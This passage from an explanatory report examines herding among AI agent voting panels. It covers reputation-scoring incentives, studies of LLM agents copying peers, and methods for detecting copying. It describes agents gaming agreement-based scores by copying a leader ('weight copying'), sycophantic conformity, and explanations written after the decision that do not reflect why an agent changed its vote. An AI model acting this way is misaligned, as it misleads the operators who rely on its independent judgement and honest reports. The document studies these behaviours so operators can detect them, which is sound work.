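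Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able managers to make some of the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their article, showed that the original model requires this only for one exact starting belief about whether the investment is good. In general, the second manager may copy the first even when their evidence is independent. Shared errors strengthen the tendency to copy, because if able agents usually make the same mistakes, two agents who disagree both look less able. That gives agents in a clone group an extra reason to avoid disagreeing with a leader.

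Rating each agent against the truth once it is known is often not enough to stop copying from paying, as *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows. In the paper's simplest example, an expert sees evidence for one of two answers and makes a report. An evaluator later learns the truth and updates its opinion of the expert. Honest reporting is possible only while the public belief in the more likely answer is no higher than the expert's expected accuracy. Above that level, an expert whose evidence points to the other answer is more likely to look able if it reports what everyone already expects.

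For a follower in the nine-agent panel, the limit is 70%. When a leader that is 80% accurate votes yes, the public belief in yes rises to 80%, so a follower that cares only about its reputation copies the leader. A follower that cared only about being right would do the same.

The public belief can also be high before anyone votes. *Improving the Resiliency of Decentralized Crowdsourced Blockchain Oracles* (Blanco, Shi and colleagues, 2023) discusses agents that monitor whether a cloud-computing provider has broken its service agreement, which rarely happens. If there is no violation in 95% of cases, an agent that always votes no is right 95% of the time, while one that relies on its own 70% accurate evidence is right 70% of the time. Blanco and colleagues assume a smaller reward for voting no, to stop agents from collecting rewards without checking. Hiding the leader's vote would make no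 difference here, because the agents already know which answer is likely.

*Reputational cheap talk* proves that when evidence is more finely graded, complete honesty is impossible except in special cases. In several of its examples, experts shade their reports towards the expected answer because extreme reports are more likely to look poorly informed. In a companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert in their model can credibly convey which way its evidence points but not how strongly. If the same holds for software agents, an operator will learn little from a confidence figure attached to a vote when the agent's reputation depends on it.

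*Professional advice* also covers the case where experts speak one after another. The early experts provide information, but after a finite number of reports the public belief becomes so strong that later experts add nothing, even though the question is still unsettled. Ranking the experts against one another may not help either, since *Reputational cheap talk* finds that this doesn't change their incentives if their evidence is independent. A contest with a single winner, however, might give them a reason to differ.

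These results apply to ideally rational experts, and people seem to be less honest than the theory requires. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on the same game, found widespread misreporting even when honest reporting could have been an equilibrium.

### Scores based on agreement

Many systems cannot check votes against the truth. Blanco and colleagues observe that in a blockchain oracle, the result of the vote is the closest thing available to the truth. They therefore raise an agent's reputation when it votes with the consensus and lower it when it doesn't. Johnson's scoring rule also partly rewards agreement with the consensus.

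Johnson's formula, α/(α+β), with α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, is a Beta reputation. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the record. The score is the average of that distribution, assuming every rate was equally likely at the start. With a long record, the score approaches the agent's actual rate of good outcomes. The formula itself neither rewards nor penalizes copying. That depends on whether a "good outcome" means voting for the right answer or for the winning one.

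Suppose all nine agents vote on their own evidence, and then one follower starts to copy the leader every time, so the two vote as a pair. The pair is right 80% of the time. When it is right, a correct majority needs at least three correct votes from the other seven followers, which has a probability of 0.971. When the pair is wrong, a correct majority needs at least five of the seven, which has a probability of 0.647. The group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.971 + 0.2 × 0.647, or 90.6%. The copier votes with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.971 + 0.2 × 0.353, or 84.8%.

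| | Before it copies | After it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Follower agrees with the majority | 71.8% | 84.8% |
| Follower is right | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Group is right | 91.5% | 90.6% |

Copying raises the follower's score by about 13 points if the system rewards agreement and by 10 points if it rewards accuracy, while the group loses less than one point. Rewarding accuracy is better because it penalises votes for popular mistakes, but it still rewards an agent for copying a more accurate peer.

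Under accuracy scoring, a follower gains 10 points by copying, whatever the others do. Under agreement scoring, it gains more with each new copier. If the other seven followers already copy, the majority always matches the leader's vote. A follower that still uses its own judgement then agrees with the majority only 62% of the time, and it can raise that to 100% by copying. This last independent follower would have the worst score in the panel, although it would be the only agent besides the leader to contribute any information. Agents on Bittensor earn rewards through this kind of copying, known there as weight copying.

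### How copying feeds reputation

Copying raises the leader's score too. The next table shows how often agents in the nine-agent panel vote with the majority when all eight followers copy at the same rate.

| Copying rate c | Leader agrees with majority | Follower agrees with majority | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 71.8% | 91.5% |
| 0.25 | 90.2% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
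| 0.75 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

The leader is right 80% of the time in every row, but at c = 0.5 its agreement score would be almost 98%. Followers that see this score have more reason to copy the leader, so the majority matches the leader's vote more often and the score rises further. At c = 1, all nine agents have perfect agreement scores and the group is at its least accurate.

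If the system scores accuracy instead, the leader's score settles at 80% and copying cannot raise it. But the followers' scores also rise towards 80%, so the operator gradually loses the ability to tell which agent has the better judgement.

The cycle is stronger when reputation also determines voting weight. In one of the schemes Blanco and colleagues propose, each agent's weight is its share of the total reputation among the agents voting. Reputation in this scheme is a running total, not an average, so it grows with every vote for the winning side. Suppose agents start with 10 points and gain or lose one point per vote. After 100 questions, the leader of the independent panel would have about 68 points and nearly seven times the weight of a newcomer that might be just as good. A Beta score stays between 0 and 1, so a long voting record alone cannot produce such a gap.

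Blanco and colleagues recognise this problem and call it the Matthew effect, the tendency for early advantages to grow. Their second scheme divides agents into bands by reputation and gives everyone in a band the same weight. This limits how much weight a leader can accumulate, but reputation still comes from agreement. They also point out that attackers who control more than half the votes in a round always win it, so their reputation never falls. An honest leader that most of the panel copies is protected in the same way, because its mistakes become the official answer and count as successes.

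In the reputational voter model, large groups agree very slowly because the minority tends to outrank the majority. According to *Reputation-Driven Voting Dynamics*, this happens because each voter who switches sides has a fairly low rank, so the switch lowers the average rank of the side they join and raises that of the side they leave.

In the voter model, a voter gains rank by winning a single encounter, so someone in a small minority can keep rising. A system that scores agreement with the majority lowers that voter's reputation on every question, so it should speed up consensus where the voter model slows it down. When the physicists fixed the ranking in advance, the time to consensus grew only in proportion to the number of voters. The group also always ended up with the opinion its highest-ranked voter held at the start, because nobody could convert that voter. Something close to this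 happens in a panel whose leader never changes.

### Questions to ask of a voting system

An operator can find most of the incentives to copy by reading the system's rules and asking four questions.

1. What can an agent see before it votes? A vote shown beside a name and a high score, but without the evidence for it, gives followers the most reason to copy and the least chance of noticing a mistake. If agents can see the evidence itself, later ones can combine it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a long enough run of contrary evidence would then eventually change the group's behaviour. Running totals and lists of past results also count, since either can tell an agent which answer is likely to win.
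2. When can it see this? The order matters most if the strongest agent usually votes first, or if agents may wait for others. A rule that lets agents change their votes before the deadline has the same effect as letting them wait.
3. How predictable is the answer? If one answer is right much more often than a typical agent is, agents can score well by always choosing it, even when they see no votes at all.
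4. What raises an agent's score? The rules should state whether the system compares a vote with the truth, with the majority or with one particular agent. It is also worth asking what the score affects, such as payment, voting weight or whether the agent stays on the panel.

The operator can use past votes to test whether the rules reward copying, provided that the agents cast them without seeing one another's. The operator replaces all of one follower's votes with the leader's, works out the new majority decisions, and recalculates the follower's score. If the score rises, the rules reward copying. If the group's accuracy on questions with known answers also falls, the rules reward copying that harms the group. The operator then repeats the test with all the other followers already copying, because some rules look much worse once copying is common. In the nine-agent panel, the gain from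 copying under agreement scoring grows from 13 points in the first test to 38 in the second.

A rule that scores every agent on whether the panel's decision was right passes the first test, since copying lowers the follower's score from 91.5% to 90.6%. In the second test, the follower scores 80% whether or not it copies, because its single vote can no longer change the result. Agents therefore have a small incentive not to start copying, but none to stop once everyone else does it. If checking the evidence takes any effort, even that small incentive may be too weak, because an agent that does the work raises its score by less than one point.

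## Testing whether language-model agents follow trusted peers

A rational agent will often copy a better-informed peer, and many scoring rules reward it for doing so. Language models may behave differently. To test this, researchers ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 that showed models other agents' votes, assessments, arguments, names or track records. Most of the experiments included a comparison with models that saw less of this information.

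Most of this work measures how agents respond to a majority, or to whatever is already popular. Mirror voting is a narrower behavior in which an agent gives a vote extra weight because of who cast it. Experiments on majorities can show that visible votes make agents less independent, but not whether a reputation score beside a vote adds to the effect.

### Visible votes

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) work as a group on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for another agent's, and any new proposal restarted the voting. The answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of questions when agents could not see the votes already cast, and on 67.8% when they could see who had voted for what, and why.

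A good answer will often attract the first vote and then win on its merits, so only the increase of 13.7 points is evidence of herding. The increase was largest for answers by GPT-5. After getting the first vote, these answers won 40% of the time when votes were hidden and 80% when they were visible. Agents appeared under anonymous labels in both settings, so GPT-5's name can't explain this. Some agents gave the tally as a reason for their vote, noting for example that an answer "has already received the majority of votes". Tian and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two settings, so their experiment doesn't show how herding affected accuracy.

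In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sequences of choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about earlier choices, some saw how many recommendations each song had, and some saw a list sorted by those counts. They tested 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each.

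In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal to independent agents did. With sorted lists, this was true of all 13. The original human participants drifted back towards the songs that independent listeners preferred in 15 of 16 runs. The models showed no consistent drift back, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

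More capable models followed the crowd less. With sorted lists, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its departure from independent choices was −0.85, and GPT-5 departed about as far as people had. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to music while the models read lyrics. There was no correct choice of song and the agents had no reputations, so the experiment is evidence only about popularity.

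### Assessments read before voting

A visible vote carries little information, and agents might make better use of a peer's full assessment. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of agents that had failed at a task. Each agent wrote an assessment of the failure, then voted privately on which agent or component had caused it. In one condition, each agent saw only its own assessment before voting. In another, it first read a summary of everyone's assessments, including a list of the components that several agents had flagged.

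Sharing improved the individual votes of the model GPT-OSS 120B on 121 failures in small teams, taken from the Who&When benchmark. The proportion of votes that named exactly the right culprit rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's accuracy rose only from 47.9% to 49.6%, a net gain of two cases. Unanimous votes rose from 23% of cases to 69%. The independent votes were individually less accurate, but their errors were scattered enough that counting the votes canceled many of them out.

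The result was much worse on TradingAgents, a simulated trading firm with 12 agents. Group accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 83.3% to 34.3% with GPT-OSS 120B, and from 66.7% to 53.9% with GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers reran only the voting step and kept the sessions and assessments the same, so the comparison is closely matched.

The cause was a harmless fault in the firm's data feed, which reported some financial results from the future. Most agents mentioned the fault in their assessments, but when they voted alone, they usually named the real culprit. After reading that their peers suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, which used the feed, many added that agent to their votes. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes kept the culprit and added an innocent component. These votes were still partly right, but the analyst now had at least as much support as the culprit.

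A ballot that allowed only one name would have prevented this hedging, though the agents might then have dropped the culprit instead. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest testing such a rule. They did test letting the agents question one another before voting, and all three models then scored 17 to 35 points below independent voting on TradingAgents. No agent had a reputation in the experiment, so the agents were responding to how many peers shared a suspicion.

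### Debate

In a debate, agents exchange answers and reasons over several rounds. Any improvement in their answers could come from the exchange or from the extra time to think. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated these effects by having the same agents reconsider their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. Each debate had three copies of one small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B).

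Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma. The 0.5-point gain with Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after private reconsideration, by 3.1 points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama.

Longer debates removed nearly all independence between the agents' votes. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, 12 rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes out of three, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after private reconsideration. By the usual formula for the effective number of votes, these figures correspond to correlations between agents' correctness of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it. The correlation without debate is well above zero because agents in a clone group share errors even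 when they never communicate.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Qwen had already made 65% of its changes by that point, compared with 22% when it was only reconsidering its own work. An agent may therefore decide to change its vote before it writes its explanation, so an operator shouldn't treat the explanation as a reliable account of the cause. The peers' reasoning moved Qwen's answers more than their conclusions alone did, so not every change was blind copying.

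In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) looked at what happens when most of a team is wrong. Teams of agents solved logic puzzles by working out whether each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. An agent that started a round in a correct majority nearly always stayed right. An agent that started in a wrong majority corrected itself 34.4% of the time if it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% on GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% in one team that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

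The agents behind these figures already held the wrong answer themselves, although the figures are often taken to show pressure from the majority. Without knowing how often the agents would have corrected it alone, we can't separate social pressure from weak reasoning. The study's positive result lacks the same comparison. On the smallest puzzles, the share of completely correct group solutions rose from 17% before debate to 69% after it, but the debate also led agents through the puzzle one character at a time, which might have helped even if they had worked alone.

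Wu and colleagues also let agents see one another's confidence scores, which had no significant effect on accuracy. Each agent scored itself, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of scores based on past performance.

### The shape of the network

An agent's position in a network can give it influence even if it has no reputation. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. In one arrangement, six agents reported to a hub, whose answer became the group's. In the others, the agents formed a ring and exchanged judgements with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

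In most runs, a formula combined each agent's judgement with its neighbours', using a weight the researchers chose. Those runs show how a given amount of conformity affects a group, but not how much the models would conform by themselves. In the runs without the formula, the models updated their own judgements. There, increasing the number of neighbours from two to six cut the time to agreement from about seven rounds to five. Accuracy rose by five points with each model, for example from 71% to 76% with GPT-4o. More contact did no visible harm, although the reported margins of error are wide enough that the gain in accuracy could be chance.

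In the hub experiments, information flowed only towards the hub. The other agents never saw its answer, so the experiments don't show whether agents follow a leader. When the hub ran on GPT-4o, it agreed with other GPT-4o agents 87% of the time and with GPT-3.5 agents 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning like its own. But copies of one model also tend to agree without any influence, which may be a simpler explanation for the gap.

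### Names, titles and track records

Agents received information about a peer's identity or reliability in only three of the seven studies. Tian and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) ranked peers by how readily they agreed with a user. Batra and colleagues varied a peer's track record, which is the most direct of the three tests of whether agents follow trusted peers.

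GPT-5's answer won on 40.9% of questions when agents could see who wrote each answer, up from 29.8% when they could not. Working alone, GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of these questions, slightly less often than Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its name didn't indicate a better answer. The increase doesn't prove that other agents deferred to GPT-5, because GPT-5 also voted for itself more often when it could see its own name (88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%). Ties also rose, from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, as more agents voted for their own answers.

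In the experiment on track records, an agent had already argued for one answer and then read a peer's argument for another. A note described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record "on questions like this". Batra and colleagues measured how the description changed the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. They report the changes as logarithms, which convert to these multipliers:

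| Model | Strong record instead of poor | Professor instead of ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.40 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.72 | 2.21 |

If an agent would choose the answer of a peer with a poor record 30% of the time, these multipliers imply that a strong record would raise this to 43% with Qwen, 51% with Llama and 74% with Gemma. The record mattered more than the title in every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The effect therefore comes partly from distrust of poor records and partly from attraction to strong ones.

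The descriptions were arbitrary labels, so the models responded to a claimed record without any evidence that it was true. An inflated score would presumably influence them just as much as an accurate one. Still, the experiment measured only one agent's preference when facing one peer, who was described in words such as "strong" and "poor". None of the seven studies showed followers a numerical score like Johnson's beside a leader's vote and then measured the majority's accuracy.

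Batra and colleagues cite several related experiments with mixed results. Vijjini and colleagues found that agents playing high-status characters were more persuasive. Two other studies, one by Ko and colleagues and one by Guo and colleagues, found that apparent experts can override an agent's correct reasoning. But Pappu and colleagues found that teams of agents sometimes give known experts too little weight.

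### Why models follow their peers

One explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the model may learn to agree. Kasprova and colleagues give this as a cause of sycophancy towards users, and a model that has learned to agree with users might also agree with other agents.

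Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) argue in *Not Just RLHF* that better alignment training alone won't solve the problem among agents. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. According to Batra and colleagues, Kumarappan and Mujoo traced peer pressure to a group of the models' middle layers and found that a single correct dissenter made models much less likely to give in. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, could plausibly pick up the same tendency from human writing, where people often defer to experts and majorities.

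The experiments above can't show whether preference training is the main reason agents follow trusted peers, because they used models that had already had further training. A better test would give the same questions and peer votes to a base model and to its preference-trained version. If both followed trusted peers equally often, preference training could not be the main cause.

Following a peer can also be a reasonable response to uncertainty. A peer's vote is evidence about the right answer, and should be stronger evidence if the peer has a good record. This would fit the findings that less capable models follow more and that models gave more weight to records than to titles. But capable models also differ from weaker ones in their training, so the pattern doesn't rule out the other explanations.

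The cause of copying mainly affects which remedies are worth an operator's time. If preference training is responsible, a differently trained model may copy less. If copying comes from base models or from sensible inference, changing the model may help little, and the operator will have to change what agents can see.

### Does reputation information help?

The best evidence that language-model agents follow trusted peers comes from Kasprova and colleagues. Six Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discussed multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. Each agent decided whether the user was right, saw its peers' decisions and could then revise its own over several rounds. In some discussions, agents also saw a ranking of their peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The most effective ranking raised the accuracy of the final majority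 by 10.5 points.

The ranking also changed whom the agents followed. Without it, the smallest Llama model switched to a position the 8-billion-parameter Llama had just held in 21% of its changes. With it, that share fell to 10%, and more of the changes followed Qwen models. The improvement carried over to 15 new subjects without new rankings. Kasprova and colleagues also report that their rankings outperformed random ones.

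The design probably exaggerates the benefit. Because the user was always wrong, disagreeing with the user was always correct, and any hint that made agents suspicious of agreement would tend to raise their accuracy. The random rankings partly control for this because they contained the same wording. A fuller test would include users who are sometimes right, since the same suspicion could then make agents reject good answers.

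How the researchers built the ranking may matter as much as the ranking itself. The most effective version ranked models on questions each had answered alone, so no model could improve its position by agreeing with its peers. Many reputation systems instead reward votes for the winning side, so a leader's score rises when others copy its votes. Followers who saw that score would have a false reason to copy even more.

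Accurate information about a peer's reliability can help or harm a panel, depending on whether it warns agents about a weak peer or recommends a strong one. If the leader of the nine-agent panel is right only 60% of the time and followers copy it half the time, a warning that stopped the copying would raise the panel's accuracy from 64.1% to 88.8%. If the leader is right 80% of the time and nobody copies it yet, a recommendation that led followers to copy it half the time would lower the panel's accuracy from 91.5% to 81.9%.

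The case for keeping track records is stronger than the case for showing them to every voter. An operator can use the records to give a good agent's vote more weight without showing them to the other agents. If eight followers see the leader's record and copy its vote, the leader's judgement may be counted up to nine times, even though nobody decided that it deserves that much weight.

### A test for one's own agents

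None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the effect of a record varied widely even among three small models. Operators therefore need to test their own agents, with their own prompts and score format. The earlier comparison of hidden and visible votes measures how much copying reduces accuracy. The test below shows whether agents copy their peers because of reputation.

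It starts with questions that have known answers. Each agent answers alone, and the operator keeps the cases in which a peer gave a different answer. Real answers from other agents are better than invented ones, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. The operator then gives the agent each question again, along with its own first answer, under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent also sees | What it measures |
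|---|---|---|
| Second look | Nothing else | How often the agent changes its mind anyway |
| Unnamed vote | One peer's vote for the other answer | The effect of any peer |
| High score | The same vote beside a high reputation score | The effect of a good reputation |
| Low score | The same vote beside a low reputation score | The effect of a poor reputation |
| Unnamed majority | Several unnamed votes for the other answer | The effect of numbers |

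1. Run every condition in a fresh session, so that the agent can't remember its earlier replies. Keep the wording the same apart from the information being tested. If the real system shows reasons as well as votes, run a second set with the peer's reasons included.
2. Show each vote with both scores, whether the vote is right or wrong. If high scores appeared mostly beside correct votes, the agent might seem to follow reputation when it was really recognising better answers.
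3. For each condition, calculate how often the agent ends on the peer's answer. The difference between the high-score and low-score conditions is the effect of reputation. Comparing each with the unnamed vote shows whether agents are drawn to high scores or put off by low ones.
4. Calculate these rates separately for correct and incorrect peer votes. An agent that weighs the evidence will switch more often when the peer is right. If a high score increases switching by the same amount in both cases, the agent is trusting the score without checking the answer.
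5. Turn the result into a copying rate. If the agent ends on the peer's answer with frequency a after a second look and v in the high-score condition, then c = (v − a)/(1 − a). With rates of 8% and 40%, for example, c is about 35%. Use the cases where the peer was wrong, because those are the ones in which copying does damage.
6. Compare that rate with the tipping point, above which followers are more likely than not to repeat a leader's mistake. For questions with two options, it is 1 − 1/(2m), where m is how often followers working alone are right on the questions the leader gets wrong. It comes to 17% if m is 60%, 29% if m is 70% and 44% if m is 90%. A rate below the tipping point can still lower a small panel's accuracy.

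About 300 cases with correct peer votes and 300 with incorrect ones are enough for a first estimate. If an agent responds differently to the two scores in 20% of cases, the margin of error on the reputation effect is about plus or minus five percentage points in each group. When several agents answer the same question, their results are not independent, so the operator should calculate the margin by resampling whole questions, as Batra and colleagues did.

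It also helps to separate easy questions from hard ones, for instance by asking each agent the same question several times and checking how consistent its answers are. An average copying rate of 20% could mean 5% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, where the leader is also most likely to be wrong.

Copying can make each follower more accurate but the panel less accurate, so a good result for individual agents does not by itself justify showing scores. As a final test, the operator should run the whole panel with votes visible, once with the agents' real scores and once without scores, and compare the accuracy of the majority and the share of unanimous votes that are wrong. The operator should repeat the test after any change of model, because the same description of a peer's record changed the odds nearly four times as much with Gemma as with Qwen.

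## Detecting copying in a record of votes

Counting how often two agents agree is a poor way to look for copying, because accurate agents agree whenever they are both right. In the nine-agent panel, two followers that copy the leader half the time vote the same way on 70.5% of questions. Two agents that have no contact and are each right 82% of the time agree just as often. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign. Such agreement justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show that anyone copied.

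What else an operator can learn depends on their access. They can look for shared errors using only old votes, but other methods require timestamps, a private vote before the public one, control over what agents see, or the models' internal activations.

### Shared errors

A question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so it is more surprising for two agents to choose the same wrong answer than the same right one. Suppose two agents both get the same five questions wrong, with four options each, and their wrong answers match every time. If the three wrong options are equally likely and the errors are independent, the probability of a match is 1/3 on each question and (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, on all five.

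The probability that two agents match by luck is not the probability that they are innocent. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and if every pair had five joint errors, the chance that at least one pair matched on all five by luck could be as high as 15%. An operator who searches every pair therefore needs stronger evidence than one who already suspected a particular pair.

A bigger problem is that wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of them attracts 80% of errors and the other two attract 10% each, independent errors match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Models with similar training are also drawn to the same mistakes. Both effects make five matches much less remarkable:

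| Why two wrong answers might match | Chance of one match | Chance of five matches |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, with equally tempting options | 33% | 1 in 243 |
| Typical similarity between models | 60% | 1 in 13 |
| One very tempting option | 66% | 1 in 8 |
| Two closely related models | 97% | 6 in 7 |

The figures of 60% and 97% come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. The models answered separately, so none of these matches came from copying. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading a panel's models could make agents that didn't copy look more as if they had.

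Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Anyone who tested for copying by shared errors alone would conclude that one had copied the other.

A faulty answer key can also cause a false alarm. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of these questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

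Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting options by using other models as a baseline. To judge one pair among 38 models, they work out how often wrong answers from the other 36 match on each question. They combine this with the pair's own error rates to get an expected level of agreement, and then calculate:

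score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that the pair shares no more errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The models had no contact, yet their scores were above zero on average. They ranged from about 0.17 for pairs whose writing was most similar in structure to 0.09 for pairs whose writing was least similar. An operator should therefore compare a suspicious score with the scores of similar agents that could not have copied, rather than with zero.

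This correction can hide copying in a small panel. If the other seven agents also copy the leader, their errors match too, which raises the expected agreement. The baseline should come from agents outside the panel or from a run with hidden votes.

On yes-or-no questions, two mistaken agents always give the same wrong answer, so the only evidence of copying is whether they err on the same questions. The best test compares each agent with the suspected leader. At a copying rate of 0.25, the correlation between a follower and the leader is 0.22, and an operator would need about 160 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The correlation between two followers is only 0.05, which would take about 3,100 questions to detect with the same probability.

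### Calculating the probability of copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava devised a way to calculate the probability that one source copied another (*Integrating Conflicting Data*, 2009). They wanted to combine facts from websites, such as online bookstores, that often copy one another without saying so. A bookstore's list of a book's authors corresponds to an agent's vote.

The calculation compares two explanations for a pair's answers. Either both agents always answered independently, or one of them copied the other with probability c on each question and otherwise answered independently. If each agent errs with probability ε and every question has n equally likely wrong answers, each question changes the odds of copying as follows:

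| What the two agents did | Multiply the odds by | With ε = 0.3, n = 3, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same right answer | c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c | 1.214 |
| Gave the same wrong answer | cn/ε + 1 − c | 5.5 |
| Gave different answers | 1 − c | 0.5 |

Suppose two pairs of agents each agree on 15 of 20 questions. The first pair shares ten right answers and five wrong ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.214¹⁰ × 5.5⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 1,100. The second pair shares 15 right answers, which multiplies the odds by 1.214¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 0.57. If the probability of copying was 20% beforehand, it rises to 99.6% for the first pair and falls to 13% for the second.

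An extension of the method accounts for tempting wrong options by replacing 1/n with the actual chance that two errors match. If that chance is 60%, the evidence against the first pair falls from a factor of 1,100 to about 80. That factor is still too high for agents that share a model, because the formula counts missing the same five questions as evidence of copying, and these agents tend to find the same questions hard.

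The method estimates which answers are right without an answer key, uses them to estimate who copied, discounts the copied answers and repeats. In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third. A simple majority vote is wrong about three of the researchers. The two sources not involved in the copying agree on three answers, so the first estimate gives an 87% probability that they are linked by copying. Once the method identifies those answers as right, this falls to 18%, while the probabilities for the other three sources stay above 95%.

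Shared errors can reveal copying only while enough independent sources remain to establish the right answers. If every follower always copies the leader, the leader's mistakes look like right answers, so the shared errors can't be detected.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 bookstores. It flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of stores that had at least ten books in common. They then checked the resulting author lists against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting was right for 71% of the books, allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and the most complete version of the method reached 89%. The flags were therefore useful, although nobody checked whether those stores had copied. Being copied was not a sign of quality, since a majority vote among the ten most-copied stores gave the right authors only 58% of the time.

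The method can miss agents that copy only part of the time. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, getting one false answer accepted took about 500 colluding sources when they copied 80% of their other answers, but only six when they copied half. Copying half the time is enough to remove most of the nine-agent panel's advantage over its leader.

### Finding out who copied whom

Shared errors can link two agents without showing which one copied the other. Dong and colleagues infer the direction from accuracy. When one agent copies another, many of the answers they share come from the copied agent, so the shared answers should be about as accurate as that agent's answers overall.

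Suppose a leader answers four-option questions with 80% accuracy. A follower copies the leader half the time and is right 40% of the time when it answers on its own, so its overall accuracy is 60%. When the two agree, they are right 82% of the time. That is much closer to the leader's accuracy than to the follower's, so the follower is probably the copier.

The clue is weak when the two agents are similarly accurate. In this example, about 160 questions would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true direction of copying. If the follower were right 70% of the time on its own, as in the nine-agent panel, reaching those odds would take about 1,600 questions. If both agents had the same overall accuracy, the method could not identify which one was copying the other.

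Both agents may also have copied a third agent. Eight followers of one leader form 28 pairs that can look like copying, although no follower copied another. The leader should stand out because followers correlate more strongly with it than with each other. At c = 0.5, the correlation is 0.46 between a follower and the leader and 0.21 between two followers. A clone group among the followers could obscure this pattern, because its members share errors for reasons other than copying.

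### Timestamps

An agent can copy the leader's vote only after the leader has cast it. If agents vote at different times, the operator can compare how often a follower agrees with the leader when it votes before the leader and when it votes after. In the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5, a follower agrees with the leader 62% of the time when it votes first and 81% of the time when it votes later.

The order of votes is rarely random, which can make independent votes look copied. For example, new evidence might appear after the early votes and lead both the leader and the later voters to the same answer. Or the leader may vote early mainly on easy questions, where everyone agrees. Assigning the order at random solves both problems.

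*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful measure for when agents vote over several rounds. For each pair of agents, it is the share of messages from one agent that contain the same vote the other casts next. Dividing by the number of messages keeps a pair from scoring higher just because it communicates more.

The measure also counts agents that already agreed before the message. To look for copying, the operator should count only cases where the receiver's previous vote differed from the sender's. If one agent switches to another's answer much more often than the other switches to its answer, it is probably the follower.

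Timestamps show when an agent submitted its vote, not when it decided, so an agent that just happens to vote after the leader can look like a copier. Timestamps also can't identify a follower that predicts the leader's vote from past behaviour and votes first.

### A private vote before the public one

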